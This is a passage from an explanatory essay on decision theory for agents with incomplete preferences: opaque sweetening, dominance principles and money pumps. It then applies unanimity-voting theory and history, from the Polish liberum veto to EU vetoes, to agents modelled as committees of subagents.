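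Bewley's bettor can still go wrong. If she would exchange her ticket after heads and also after tails, she gets $4.50 for certain, which is worse on both forecasts than keeping the tickets. A plan to exchange after heads but not after tails is acceptable. So once the coin has landed heads, whether she may take the $4.50 depends on what she would have done after tails. This requirement is odd because it depends on a choice she will never face, and an observer could not tell whether she met it.

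Seidenfeld also proposed a way to solve trees that satisfies *fresh start*. Huntley and Troffaes describe it as backward induction in which the agent treats her later pick among acceptable options as a chance event with completely unknown odds. In the three-pizza tree, going on is then worth anything from 1 to 3 on David's utilities, and pepperoni is worth 2. Nina therefore doesn't prefer pepperoni to going on, and if she goes on, she may take the mushroom. Her second choice no longer depends on the past, but she has violated *outcomes only*.

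### Experts who learn something new

Economists often use "dynamic consistency" for a requirement that is weaker than Hammond's and compares only two options at a time. If two policies give the same results unless some event occurs, an agent should prefer one of them in advance exactly when she would prefer it on learning that the event had occurred. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) report in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* that unanimous preferences like Bewley's meet this requirement when each expert revises her own probabilities by Bayes' rule. The three-pizza tree is not a counterexample, because Nina's ranking of each pair stays the same throughout and only the availability of pepperoni changes.

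The difficulty starts when someone has to decide even though the experts disagree. Bastianello and colleagues consider a decision maker who follows the experts when they are unanimous and otherwise picks the policy with the better worst-case estimate. In an example like theirs, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, medium or high. The experts all give low sensitivity a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for medium sensitivity range from 1/6 to 1/2. Policy F succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and policy G succeeds if it is medium or high. Tomorrow, everyone will learn whether it is high.

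| Worst-case chance of success | Policy F | Policy G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 50% | 67% |
| Tomorrow, if it isn't high | 40% | 33% |
| Today, with the enlarged group | 50% | 44% |

The decision maker picks G today but will want F tomorrow unless sensitivity turns out to be high, in which case F and G both succeed. No individual expert changes sides. Those who give medium sensitivity a probability above 1/3 favour G on both days, and those who give it a lower probability favour F.

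Bastianello and colleagues restore consistency by enlarging the group. They add experts who combine one original member's chance of a high reading with another's view of what follows if the reading isn't high. The worst cases then favour F on both days. Some of the new members hold odd opinions. One gives low sensitivity a chance of 5/9, although every original expert said 1/3. The new members also have vetoes, so the group agrees about fewer policies than before. The decision maker's complete ranking becomes consistent over time only because the unanimous preferences it is based on become less complete.

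## How should a committee choose between gambles it cannot rank state by state?

So far, John and David have mostly known what each swap would bring. When a swap is a gamble, they can both approve it today and still be certain that one of them would veto it tomorrow, however the gamble turns out. Wentworth conjectured that the argument about committees can be extended to members with beliefs, but doing so requires deciding what such a committee prefers.

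### Two closed boxes

Suppose a restaurant gives away an opera ticket in David's name and a football ticket in John's. Each man values his own ticket at 10, the other man's at nothing, and a dollar at 1. A coin toss has decided which ticket is in the left box and which in the right, and the waiter has added a dollar for each man to the left box. John and David hold the right box and may swap it for the left one.

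| David's and John's utility | Left box | Right box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opera ticket on the left | 11 and 1 | 0 and 10 |
| Football ticket on the left | 1 and 11 | 10 and 0 |
| Average | 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 |

While the boxes are closed, both men approve the swap. Once the boxes are open, John vetoes it if the opera ticket is on the left, and David vetoes it if the football ticket is there. If they had started with the left box, one of them would have vetoed a swap to the right.

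*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) poses this puzzle for a single person who has no preference between A and B, and still has none when a dollar is added to either. Philosophers call the case opaque sweetening because the chooser can't see which item has the extra dollar. Nina, who has John and David's joint preferences, is in this position, and the question is whether she must take the left box.

The two men can vote on closed boxes without exposing themselves to a money pump. They never accept a swap that lowers either man's expected utility, calculated with his own probabilities. So if a man updates his probabilities by Bayes' rule, no series of swaps can leave him worse off in every possible outcome, even if the other man's probabilities differ.

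### The case for taking the dollar

Prospectism, Hare's rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing those preferences. The left box has the highest expected utility on every completion. Each box is equally likely to hold either ticket, so whatever utilities we assign to the tickets, they add the same amount to each box's expected utility, and the extra dollar makes the left box's higher.

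Another argument uses *stochastic dominance*, which doesn't need utilities. By this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example in which one bet pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but anyone who likes money should take the first, because an even chance of $4 or $2 is better than an even chance of $3 or $1. It doesn't matter which side of the coin pays which prize. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should compare gambles this way even when we can't compare some of their outcomes.

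The principle needs careful wording when preferences have gaps. Under Francis and Gustafsson's definition, gambles are compared, for each possible outcome, by their chance of bringing something at least as good. Suppose one coin toss decides between sausage and cheese pizza, and another between anchovy and pepperoni. Each toss has an even chance of bringing something at least as good as anchovy, and likewise for pepperoni. Both are certain to bring something at least as good as cheese, but only the first can bring anything at least as good as sausage. The definition therefore requires the pair to prefer the first toss. The veto rule, however, favours the second, because David's average utility is 2 from the first and 2.5 from the second, while John's is 2 from both.

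The problem disappears if we call one gamble better only when we can produce it from the other by moving probability from some outcomes to preferred ones. Then no member's average can fall. The left box passes this stricter test because we can produce it by moving each ticket's even chance to the same ticket plus a dollar.

### The case for leaving it

Nina can answer that she would have no preference between the boxes if they were open. If the opera ticket is on the left, she has no preference between that ticket with a dollar and the football ticket. If the football ticket is on the left, she has no preference between that ticket with a dollar and the opera ticket. She doesn't prefer the left box's contents in either case, so she can ask why she should have to take that box.

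Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*, defend her with Competitiveness, a weaker version of a dominance principle. Competitiveness permits her to keep the right box because that box does no worse in either case, and they reject prospectism because it forbids her to keep it. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a similar constraint and argues that every decision theory then available for Ruth Chang's relation of parity violates it. Francis and Gustafsson call their version of the principle Statewise Maximality.

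One argument for it is that we may defer to a better-informed version of ourselves. Nina knows she won't prefer the left box when she sees what is in it, so she needn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't adopt every attitude we expect to have later. Suppose the opera ticket is in both boxes, but a coin toss decides which one also has the dollar. Nina knows she won't be indifferent once the boxes are open, yet she should be indifferent while they are closed.

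Limiting deference to attitudes that would settle a choice doesn't help. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a bet wins $1 or loses $3. She knows that her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but she should still refuse both. Francis and Gustafsson accept deference when we know which option our informed selves will prefer, but see no reason to extend it to a mere lack of preference.

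A second argument for Statewise Maximality is that decision theory should help us get final outcomes we prefer, and the left box can't do that for Nina. Francis and Gustafsson reply by appealing to the considerations behind her preferences. In their example, a person can't rank a career in law against one in poetry, because law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. She has two options that give opposite careers depending on a coin toss, and one of them adds a dollar to the salary. Each option is more fulfilling on one side of the coin, by the same amount, but the option with the extra dollar pays better overall.

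This reply fits John and David even better, because each consideration is now one person's preferences. Swapping gains David 11 if the opera ticket is on the left and loses him 9 if it is on the right, so his expected gain is 1, and so is John's. Neither man has a gap in his preferences, so neither has reason to hesitate while the boxes are closed. The puzzle arises only when we ask what the pair prefer as a single agent.

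### A proof that uses a bad pizza

Francis and Gustafsson also try to prove that Nina must take the dollar. They call someone coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if she doesn't mind which one she gets on heads and which on tails. Nobody doubts that Nina should be coin-flip indifferent between anchovy and cheese pizza, or between pepperoni and cheese, because cheese is worse in every respect she cares about. They then argue that the same holds for anchovy and pepperoni, which she can't rank.

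| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Cheese |
| G2 | Cheese | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| G3 | Pepperoni | Cheese | Anchovy |
| G4 | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Cheese |

The three states are equally likely. Each gamble becomes the next by swapping cheese with one other pizza between two states, so Nina is indifferent at every step. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G1 and G4. Both give her cheese in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She must therefore be indifferent between the two orders of anchovy and pepperoni in the other two states.

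The same reasoning applies to the tickets. The left box would be exactly as good as the right without the dollar, and adding the dollar makes it better in both states. By transitivity, Nina must prefer the left box to the right.

The proof assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. It also assumes coin-flip indifference when one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect. Anyone who thinks Nina may keep the right box must reject one of these assumptions. Rejecting the last would be drastic, because an agent would then care which side of the coin brings the better of two prizes even when she can easily rank them.

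*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (Doody 2019) argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. So an agent with preference gaps, which already faces non-forcing money pumps, may be worse off if it also gives up transitivity. The sure-thing principle is the most promising principle to reject. People who make the choices that Allais described already violate it, and another puzzle about gaps gives a reason to doubt a closely related principle.

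### Marbles and matchsticks

Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks but can't always decide how many of one to give up for the other. She has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four matchsticks but losing two marbles. The same is true of gaining four marbles but losing two matchsticks. Someone offers her a coin toss between the two trades. Her average gain would be one matchstick and one marble, which she would happily accept if it were certain. She cares about a tenth marble as much as a fourth, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. Should she prefer the toss to what she has?

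Lederman first thought not, because Mira will go home with one trade or the other, and she prefers neither to keeping what she has. He generalizes this as *Negative Dominance*, the principle that an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He adds that an average leaves out how the gains and losses are paired. A toss that either gave Mira four of each object or took away two of each would have the same average.

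But the opposite answer follows from Independence, the condition that mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change their order. In each game below, all prizes are equally likely, and the numbers are the matchsticks and marbles gained.

| Game | Prizes | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 0) | What Mira has |
| 2 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | As good as game 1 |
| 3 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better than game 2 |
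| 4 | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | As good as game 3 |

Game 2 combines a fair bet in matchsticks with a fair bet in marbles, and Mira is indifferent to each. Game 3 adds four marbles to one of the losses and four matchsticks to the other. We get game 4 by averaging the two prizes that have four matchsticks, then the two that have four marbles. Each average involves only one kind of object, so it discards no trade-offs. Mira must therefore prefer game 4, the original toss, to what she has.

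In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves the conflict more generally, including for agents who accept some trade-offs between the two objects. The proof requires an agent that cannot rank two trades against what it has but prefers something between them. Lederman then constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence.

Negative Dominance doesn't forbid taking the extra dollar in the boxes, because the left box may hold the opera ticket and a dollar, the right box may hold the ticket alone, and Nina prefers the ticket with the dollar. Lederman shows that his principle is compatible with stochastic dominance. In this respect it is weaker than Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's "Vagueness Sure Thing" axiom, which blocks a preference whenever we can pair up the outcomes of two gambles so that the agent can't rank the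 outcomes within either pair, as we can with the boxes.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance too. Their counterexample is a choice between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, and a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and vacation linearly should prefer the first job, even if she can't rank it against either of the jobs in the toss. They say the principle involves an "overall-ranking fetish", because it requires her to care about how whole outcomes rank rather than about the money and the vacation.

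This dispute seems hard to settle when the chooser is a single person. Lederman's theory has to compare some pairs of gambles differently once the same prize is mixed into both, and Seidenfeld's example of the cautious bettor shows that this can cause trouble in sequential choice. But it is strange for Mira to want a coin toss between two trades when she wants neither.

Negative Dominance is much less plausible for a committee. In the dialogue about markets, Alice and Bob both expected to gain by promising to accept whichever million-dollar trade a coin toss would bring. Neither trade has both members' approval, so the principle implies that the pair don't prefer making the promise. But they could explain their joint preference by pointing to their individual preferences.

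### When a plan is worse in one state and unrankable in the others

Readers argued about a third principle in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, where they discussed an agent that can keep A or take B without knowing whether it will later get the chance to swap B for A plus a dollar. One commenter argued that keeping A is a dominated plan, because if the chance comes, the agent has A when it could have had A plus a dollar, and if it doesn't, the agent has A instead of B and can't rank the two.

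Thornley called this relation "statewise pseudodominance" and denied that a rational agent has to respect it. Suppose the chance to swap the football ticket for the opera ticket and a dollar comes only one time in ten. Keeping the opera ticket is worth 10 to David and 0 to John, while taking the football ticket and hoping to swap is worth 1.1 to David and 9.1 to John. The commenter's rule would require the pair to give up the opera ticket, even though David would lose most of his expected value.

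The commenter objected that Thornley was allowing preferences between gambles that didn't come from preferences between final outcomes. If an agent could have any such preferences, we could conclude nothing about how it must behave before reaching a final outcome. Thornley answered that an agent's preferences between gambles can depend on the probabilities as well as the outcomes.

He also argued that the rule produces cycles. His argument works with a single coin toss, although the commenter suspected him of changing the states between comparisons. Let A be the opera ticket and B the football ticket.

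| Gamble | Heads | Tails | David's average | John's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | B | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | B less $1 | A plus $1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | A | A | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | A less $1 | B plus $1 | 5 | 5 |

The pair ranks gamble 1 above gamble 2 on heads, gamble 2 above gamble 3 on tails, gamble 3 above gamble 4 on heads, and gamble 4 above gamble 1 on tails. In each comparison, they can't rank the two gambles on the other side of the coin. Under the rule, they therefore prefer each gamble to the next and the last to the first. This is true even if the coin is biased, as long as both sides have some chance.

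A trader could money-pump such an agent by leading it from gamble 1 through gambles 4, 3 and 2 and back. John and David would refuse the first swap, because it lowers John's average from 10 to 5. Francis and Gustafsson give a cycle with three gambles, which shows that the same rule fails even among gambles that offer identical chances of identical prizes. (They point out that an earlier attempt by Bader at such an example doesn't work.)

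The commenter then tried to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences would pay to fill them. He noticed that his first version relied on pseudodominance, and repaired it by keeping the chance of B fixed and moving probability only from A to A plus a dollar. He later concluded that he had misread the Caprice Rule, which wouldn't have chosen A where he had assumed it would.

Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract uses the same method and is a case of opaque sweetening. The pair don't prefer the new pizza to the old one on any single evening. The contract is better only because, over all evenings, it replaces a half chance of mushroom with a half chance of pepperoni.

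If Bales, Cohen and Handfield are right, Nina may decline to fill the gaps in her preferences in this way, even though she would get better pizzas more often. The argument that a single agent will complete its own preferences depends on something like stochastic dominance. John and David don't need to settle that question, because each has complete preferences and expects to gain by signing.

### Voting before or after the toss

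The principles imply different choices for a committee that holds the right box, or for one that can play Mira's game with David collecting the matchsticks and John collecting the marbles.

| Principle | Swap for the left box? | Play Mira's game? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each member votes on expected utility | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance | Yes | No |
| Statewise Maximality | Optional | Optional |

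A committee that votes on expected utility should vote while the boxes are closed. If it waits until they are open, one member will veto the swap, and each man will miss out on an average gain of $1. Each would therefore pay up to $1 to stop the waiter from opening the boxes before the vote. A person with a utility function has no such reason to avoid free information about her options.

An early vote on the boxes also needs no outside enforcement. If the opera ticket turns out to be on the left, John will want to swap back, but the left box is now the status quo and David can veto the swap. In Mira's game, the loser still has to hand over two marbles or matchsticks after the toss, so the players should put up their stakes in advance. The pizza contract needs more enforcement than either, because a member has to allow a swap after learning that it will hurt him.

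Keeping the boxes closed isn't enough if one member has looked inside. Suppose John knows that David has looked. David will approve the swap only if the opera ticket is on the left, so if he approves, John can infer that it is there and will veto the swap. If David vetoes, the swap fails anyway. So they keep the right box, although both would have approved the swap if neither had looked.

Whether the pair decide before or after seeing the toss matters less when the offer is repeated. Suppose they get the same offer 100 times, with a new toss each time, and each man adds up his utilities. If the opera ticket is on the left 45 to 55 times, which has a probability of about 73 per cent, the series of swaps leaves both men at least as well off, so they would approve it even after seeing every toss. With 1,000 offers, the probability that both end up at least as well off is above 99 per cent.

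Early agreement counts for less when it comes from different forecasts. Suppose David thinks heads has an 80 per cent chance, John thinks the same of tails, and a trader offers them a bet. On heads, David wins $8 and John loses $10. On tails, John wins $8 and David loses $10. Each man expects to gain $4.40, so both approve, but together they lose $2 whichever way the coin lands. Neither man is sure to lose, but they could have bet against each other and kept the $2. A vote after the toss would block the trader's bet, as it blocks the swap to the left box.

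Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend a principle about moral value, that we should decide as we would with full information, and use it to argue against always following what everyone prefers in advance. Suppose a chair can either give John and David 4 each or toss a coin for a prize worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Both men prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. But if the chair cares enough about equality, she will prefer 4 each to either result of the toss, so under the principle she should overrule them. The chair differs from Nina because she knows she will prefer the equal division however the coin lands, whereas Nina knows only that she will have no preference.

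## What does unanimity cost in real groups?

Under the veto rule, John and David miss out on an occasional pepperoni pizza. A larger group can lose far more, because each new member might refuse. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of gaining from a proposal and otherwise loses by it, independently of the others. Two members then both approve 81 per cent of the time. Twenty members all approve only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), and a hundred members all approve about one proposal in 38,000.

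Many more proposals pass under a rule slightly weaker than unanimity. If 18 of the 20 votes are enough, 68 per cent of proposals pass, and if 15 are enough, 99 per cent do. These figures hold only if the members' interests are independent. If whatever helps one member helps them all, the group approves proposals as often as a single member would.

### The two costs of a voting rule

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only with nearly unanimous support. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost must leave everyone better off. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that Buchanan saw unanimity as the political counterpart of a market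 exchange, which needs the consent of everyone involved.

Buchanan and Tullock ask which rule a person would choose before she knows what proposals will come up or which side she will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, she weighs two costs. *External costs* are what she expects to lose when others make decisions that hurt her. They fall as the required majority rises, and reach zero when she has a veto. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the required majority. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. With invented figures for a group of ten, it requires eight votes:

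| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $55 | $5 | $60 |
| 6 | $35 | $10 | $45 |
| 8 | $15 | $20 | $35 |
| 9 | $6 | $40 | $46 |
| 10 | $0 | $90 | $90 |

Decision costs jump near the bottom of the table because members become harder to replace. When eight votes out of ten are enough, the others can replace a member who asks too much. When all ten are necessary, they can't, so she can try to get the whole gain for herself. Buchanan and Tullock include deals that never happen in these costs, and think the total might "approach infinity" in a group of substantial size.

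The best rule also depends on what is being decided. Someone who could lose her property will want something close to a veto, and a town may require nearly all the neighbours to agree before it rezones land. The same person will accept a smaller majority for fire safety or mosquito control. Buchanan and Tullock concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that a dictator would be best if only decision costs mattered.

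They still treat unanimity as the benchmark. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, argues that everyone would choose it if bargaining were free, because the winners from any worthwhile change could pay the losers to agree. Only a unanimous vote shows that a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps somebody and hurts nobody. A group can still agree unanimously to use a less demanding rule, if each member expects easier bargaining to help her more than being outvoted will hurt her.

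The economist Joel Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity would block a project that greatly benefits most people but slightly harms a few. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reply that there is always a version of such a project that compensates the few and could pass. This is correct in principle, but the group still has to find that version and agree on the payments.

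### Who benefits from the status quo?

Compensation can make a change acceptable to everyone without making it fair. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses, and propose taxing the residents to help pay for a device that removes it. Suppose the smoke does $100 of damage and the device costs $60. If the factory is already polluting, its owner has a veto, and the residents must pay him at least $60. If the air is clean and he needs the residents' consent to pollute it, he will buy the device himself. The air ends up clean in both cases, but the residents are at least $60 poorer if the factory was already polluting.

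The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in the 1970s that unanimity protects people from changes they haven't agreed to, but not from a status quo they never agreed to. Wicksell had already warned that just taxation presupposes a just distribution of property.

Rae had also asked in 1969 which rule lets a person get her way most often, and Michael Taylor proved that it is simple majority. If three members are each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, a member gets her way under majority rule unless both others disagree with her, which is 75 per cent of the time. Under unanimity, she can stop every change she dislikes but gets only a quarter of the changes she wants, so she gets her way 62.5 per cent of the time.

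Taylor's theorem assumes that missing a change one wants is as bad as suffering a change one opposes. Someone who fears losing her house more than she hopes for a new road can accept the theorem and still want a veto. Buchanan and Tullock could add that compensation, unlike a vote, takes into account how much each person cares. But compensation works only if the group knows or can find out how much each person cares.

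### Why payments don't always work

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can block worthwhile trades even between two people. Suppose John owns a pizza that David might buy. The pizza is worth between $0 and $12 to each man, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only his own value. They should trade whenever David values it more. But if the price depends on the values they report, David has a reason to understate his and John has a reason to overstate his.

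They could remove both temptations by having David pay John's value and John receive David's. If the pizza is worth $4 to John and $9 to David, David pays $4 and John receives $9. Each man gets the whole $5 gain, so an outsider has to supply the missing $5. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that any scheme that both men would willingly join, and that always produces the right trades, needs at least as much outside money on average. So without a subsidy, some good trades must fail. In this example, under the best unsubsidized scheme, they trade only if David values the pizza at least $3 more than John does. They trade 28 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, but keep 84 per cent of the possible gain because the trades they miss would have gained them little.

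Large groups do much worse under unanimity. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that everyone must approve. If each person's value is private and independent of the others', the chance that the group approves an efficient proposal falls toward zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the proposal is efficient.

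Suppose each member gains $10 from a proposal with probability 0.9 and loses $10 otherwise. A member who gains can pretend to lose and ask for compensation. The group can deter her only by making the proposal less likely to pass when she claims a loss.

Let g be the chance of approval when a member admits a gain, and l the chance when she claims a loss. A real loser needs an average payment of at least 10l. A gainer who claimed a loss would collect that payment and also enjoy the proposal if it passed, for a total of 20l. Honesty must be worth as much to her, and approval alone is worth 10g, so she needs an average payment of 20l − 10g. (When this is negative, she pays.) There are nine gainers for every loser on average, so the payments can balance only if

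9(20l − 10g) + 10l ≤ 0, or l ≤ 9g/19.

So each member's claim of a loss must cut the chance of approval by more than half. A rule can do this with five members, but with a hundred, it can give every member that much influence only if it almost always rejects the proposal.

| Members | No payments | Best payments, private values | Payments, known values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59% | 79% | 99% |
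| 20 | 12% | 51% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | nearly 0% | 9% | nearly 100% |

The middle column gives the highest possible chance of approval under any scheme that uses no outside money and that nobody expects to lose by joining. Payments help a group of twenty a great deal, but about half of its proposals still fail because members' values are secret. The same group could pass nearly all its proposals by majority vote, without payments or knowledge of anyone's value, if its members accepted that they would sometimes lose.

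### Bargaining in the laboratory

These theorems assume that people use their secrets whenever it benefits them. Miller and Vanberg tested Buchanan and Tullock's simpler claim that a veto makes people bargain harder even when there are no secrets. They put 48 Oxford students in groups of three and asked each group to divide £20. Half the students were in groups that needed two votes out of three to agree, and the other half were in groups that needed all three. Whenever a group failed to agree, the money shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again.

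Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. The need for a third vote explains only part of the gap, because individual students also voted differently under the two rules. Theory predicts that a student should be roughly satisfied with 30 or 31 per cent of the money. Students rejected 64 per cent of such offers under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. The rule made no difference to how they voted on higher offers.

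Students with a veto gained little by holding out. In the 22 cases where one of them rejected the proposal that counted, the rejected offer averaged 28 per cent of the original £20, or £5.60, and the next offer averaged 32 per cent of the remaining £18, or £5.76. The student gained about 16 pence, while the group lost £2.

Unanimity delayed agreement, but it also led to more equal proposals, almost all of which gave each person at least 30 per cent. Under majority rule, proposers learned to buy one vote and ignore the third person, and 78 per cent of proposals in the last ten periods left somebody with nothing. The experiment therefore supports both halves of Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off. It can't show which rule is best, however, because no decision could leave a student worse off than when she arrived. The difference in passage rates is also only just statistically significant, and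 the test may overstate that significance because it treats repeated votes by the same students as independent.

Buchanan and Tullock expected the time and effort needed to reach unanimity to rise faster in larger groups. In a second experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority rule and unanimity. Unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups, but the extra delay wasn't greater in the larger ones. So the approval calculation may overstate the difficulty of unanimity when people can adjust their proposals to win votes.

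### The Polish veto

In Poland-Lithuania's parliament, the Sejm, the *liberum veto* allowed a single deputy to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Władysław Siciński is usually credited with first using it this way, in 1652, when he refused to let a session run past its time limit. By a common count, about 150 sessions met between 1573 and 1763, and about a third passed no laws. Only one session succeeded during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763.

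The Sejm's rule was harsher than John and David's. When John vetoes anchovy, the pair keep the improvements they have already agreed on. The Sejm treated all of a session's laws as a single package, so one deputy could void them all, even if he objected to only one of them or to none.

Foreign powers took advantage of the veto. An ambassador could stop a reform by bribing one deputy, whereas under majority rule he would have had to bribe half the chamber. The safety proof doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that the committee keeps what it has when it refuses. Poland-Lithuania couldn't keep its army strong or its borders safe by refusing reforms. Its neighbours began taking its territory in 1772, and the state ceased to exist four years after the constitution of 1791 abolished the veto. The veto wasn't the only cause, since powerful families were already using it to fight each other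 and the neighbours had much larger armies.

### Unanimity in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers adopt laws, decides most matters by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The Centre for European Reform lists foreign policy, the budget, taxation and the admission of new members among the areas that still require unanimity, and reports that vetoes and veto threats have become more common in these areas.

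The best-known recent veto came early in 2026, when Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that the EU's leaders had already approved. According to Mediafax's *Adio, Veto!*, his reason was an unrelated dispute with Ukraine over an oil pipeline. *Nemecko žiada koniec práva veta v EÚ* (Info.sk, 2026) reports that the loan went ahead in April, after Orbán lost an election and Hungary withdrew its objection. Buchanan and Tullock's account of holding out fits this case better than the approval arithmetic does, because Hungary was using its consent to bargain over the pipeline.

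In September 2026, eleven EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, called for limits on foreign policy vetoes. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* describes their proposals, which include more use of "constructive abstention", where a state stays out of a decision without blocking it. They also want governments to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. Ending these links would make it harder for a state to hold out for concessions, but it could also prevent some useful deals, because a concession on another subject is one way to compensate a state that loses from a decision.

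The European Commission, the EU's executive, followed in October with a broader package. *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission wants to switch to qualified-majority voting on sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxation. The EU's treaties already allow such a switch through "passerelle" clauses. But *Už žádný další Orbán. Brusel chce kvůli potížistům osekat právo veta*, in E15, explains that governments have never used these clauses because activating one requires unanimity.

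Every state might agree to give up some vetoes behind Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty, where none can predict how the change would affect it, but real governments already know a good deal about how it would. According to Mediafax, small states value the veto as a last defence against larger ones, and none of the Baltic countries signed the September letter. States that benefit from the veto can therefore use it to block changes to the veto itself, as Rae described.

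On 15 October, the EU's leaders only "took note" of the Commission's package, Europa Press reported in *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación*. At the same meeting, they dropped a target of finishing membership talks with Montenegro by the end of the year. Taralej's *Хърватия постави осем условия пред Черна гора* links this to Croatia, which had set Montenegro eight conditions and was blocking one of the 33 chapters of the talks. Each of the 27 states must consent to closing each chapter, so closing them all takes 891 consents. In November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was still urging governments to use the tools the treaties already give them, according to Antena 3's *Ursula von der Leyen își dorește o Uniune mai mare*.

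Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the EU adds members. If each state independently approved 99 per cent of proposals, all 27 would approve the same proposal 76 per cent of the time. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has asked people to imagine an EU of 40 members by 2040, and that figure would then fall to 67 per cent. In practice, governments often change a proposal until everyone can accept it, so the EU does much better than the Sejm did. The EU's failures are also easier to see than its successes, though nobody can count the proposals that officials never made because they expected a veto.

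### Vetoes inside one mind or machine

A single agent that behaves like a committee would share some of these problems. If it accepts only what all its subagents approve, it will refuse more offers as their interests multiply, and each refusal will favour the subagents that the status quo already suits. It could also suffer as the Sejm did if its surroundings got worse while it refused to act. Someone who wanted to paralyse it would need to influence only one subagent.

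The number of subagents matters less than how much they disagree. Adding a thousand copies of David to his committee with John would produce no new refusals. Subagents that share one body or one budget may have more closely related interests than twenty separate people, in which case the 12 per cent figure would be too low.

Bargaining problems need not carry over from real groups to a committee of subagents. If the committee only describes one person's preference gaps, it has no members who could hold out for a better deal or lie about what they want. Even real subagents may be unable to hide their preferences if each can inspect the others' utilities, or if a designer wrote those utilities down. In that case, the theorems of Myerson and Satterthwaite and of Mailath and Postlewaite would not apply. But subagents that learned their goals separately, and can misreport them, would face the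 same bargaining problem as the members of a parliament.

Compensation could be harder inside a mind than in a market. John can pay David in dollars, but there is no obvious way to compensate for putting a wish for rest ahead of a wish for adventure. The agent could take a quiet weekend now in exchange for a trip later, provided something makes it keep the bargain. Without any way to compensate members, a committee whose members know everything about each other would get the results in the first column of the table, where twenty members approve 12 per cent of proposals.
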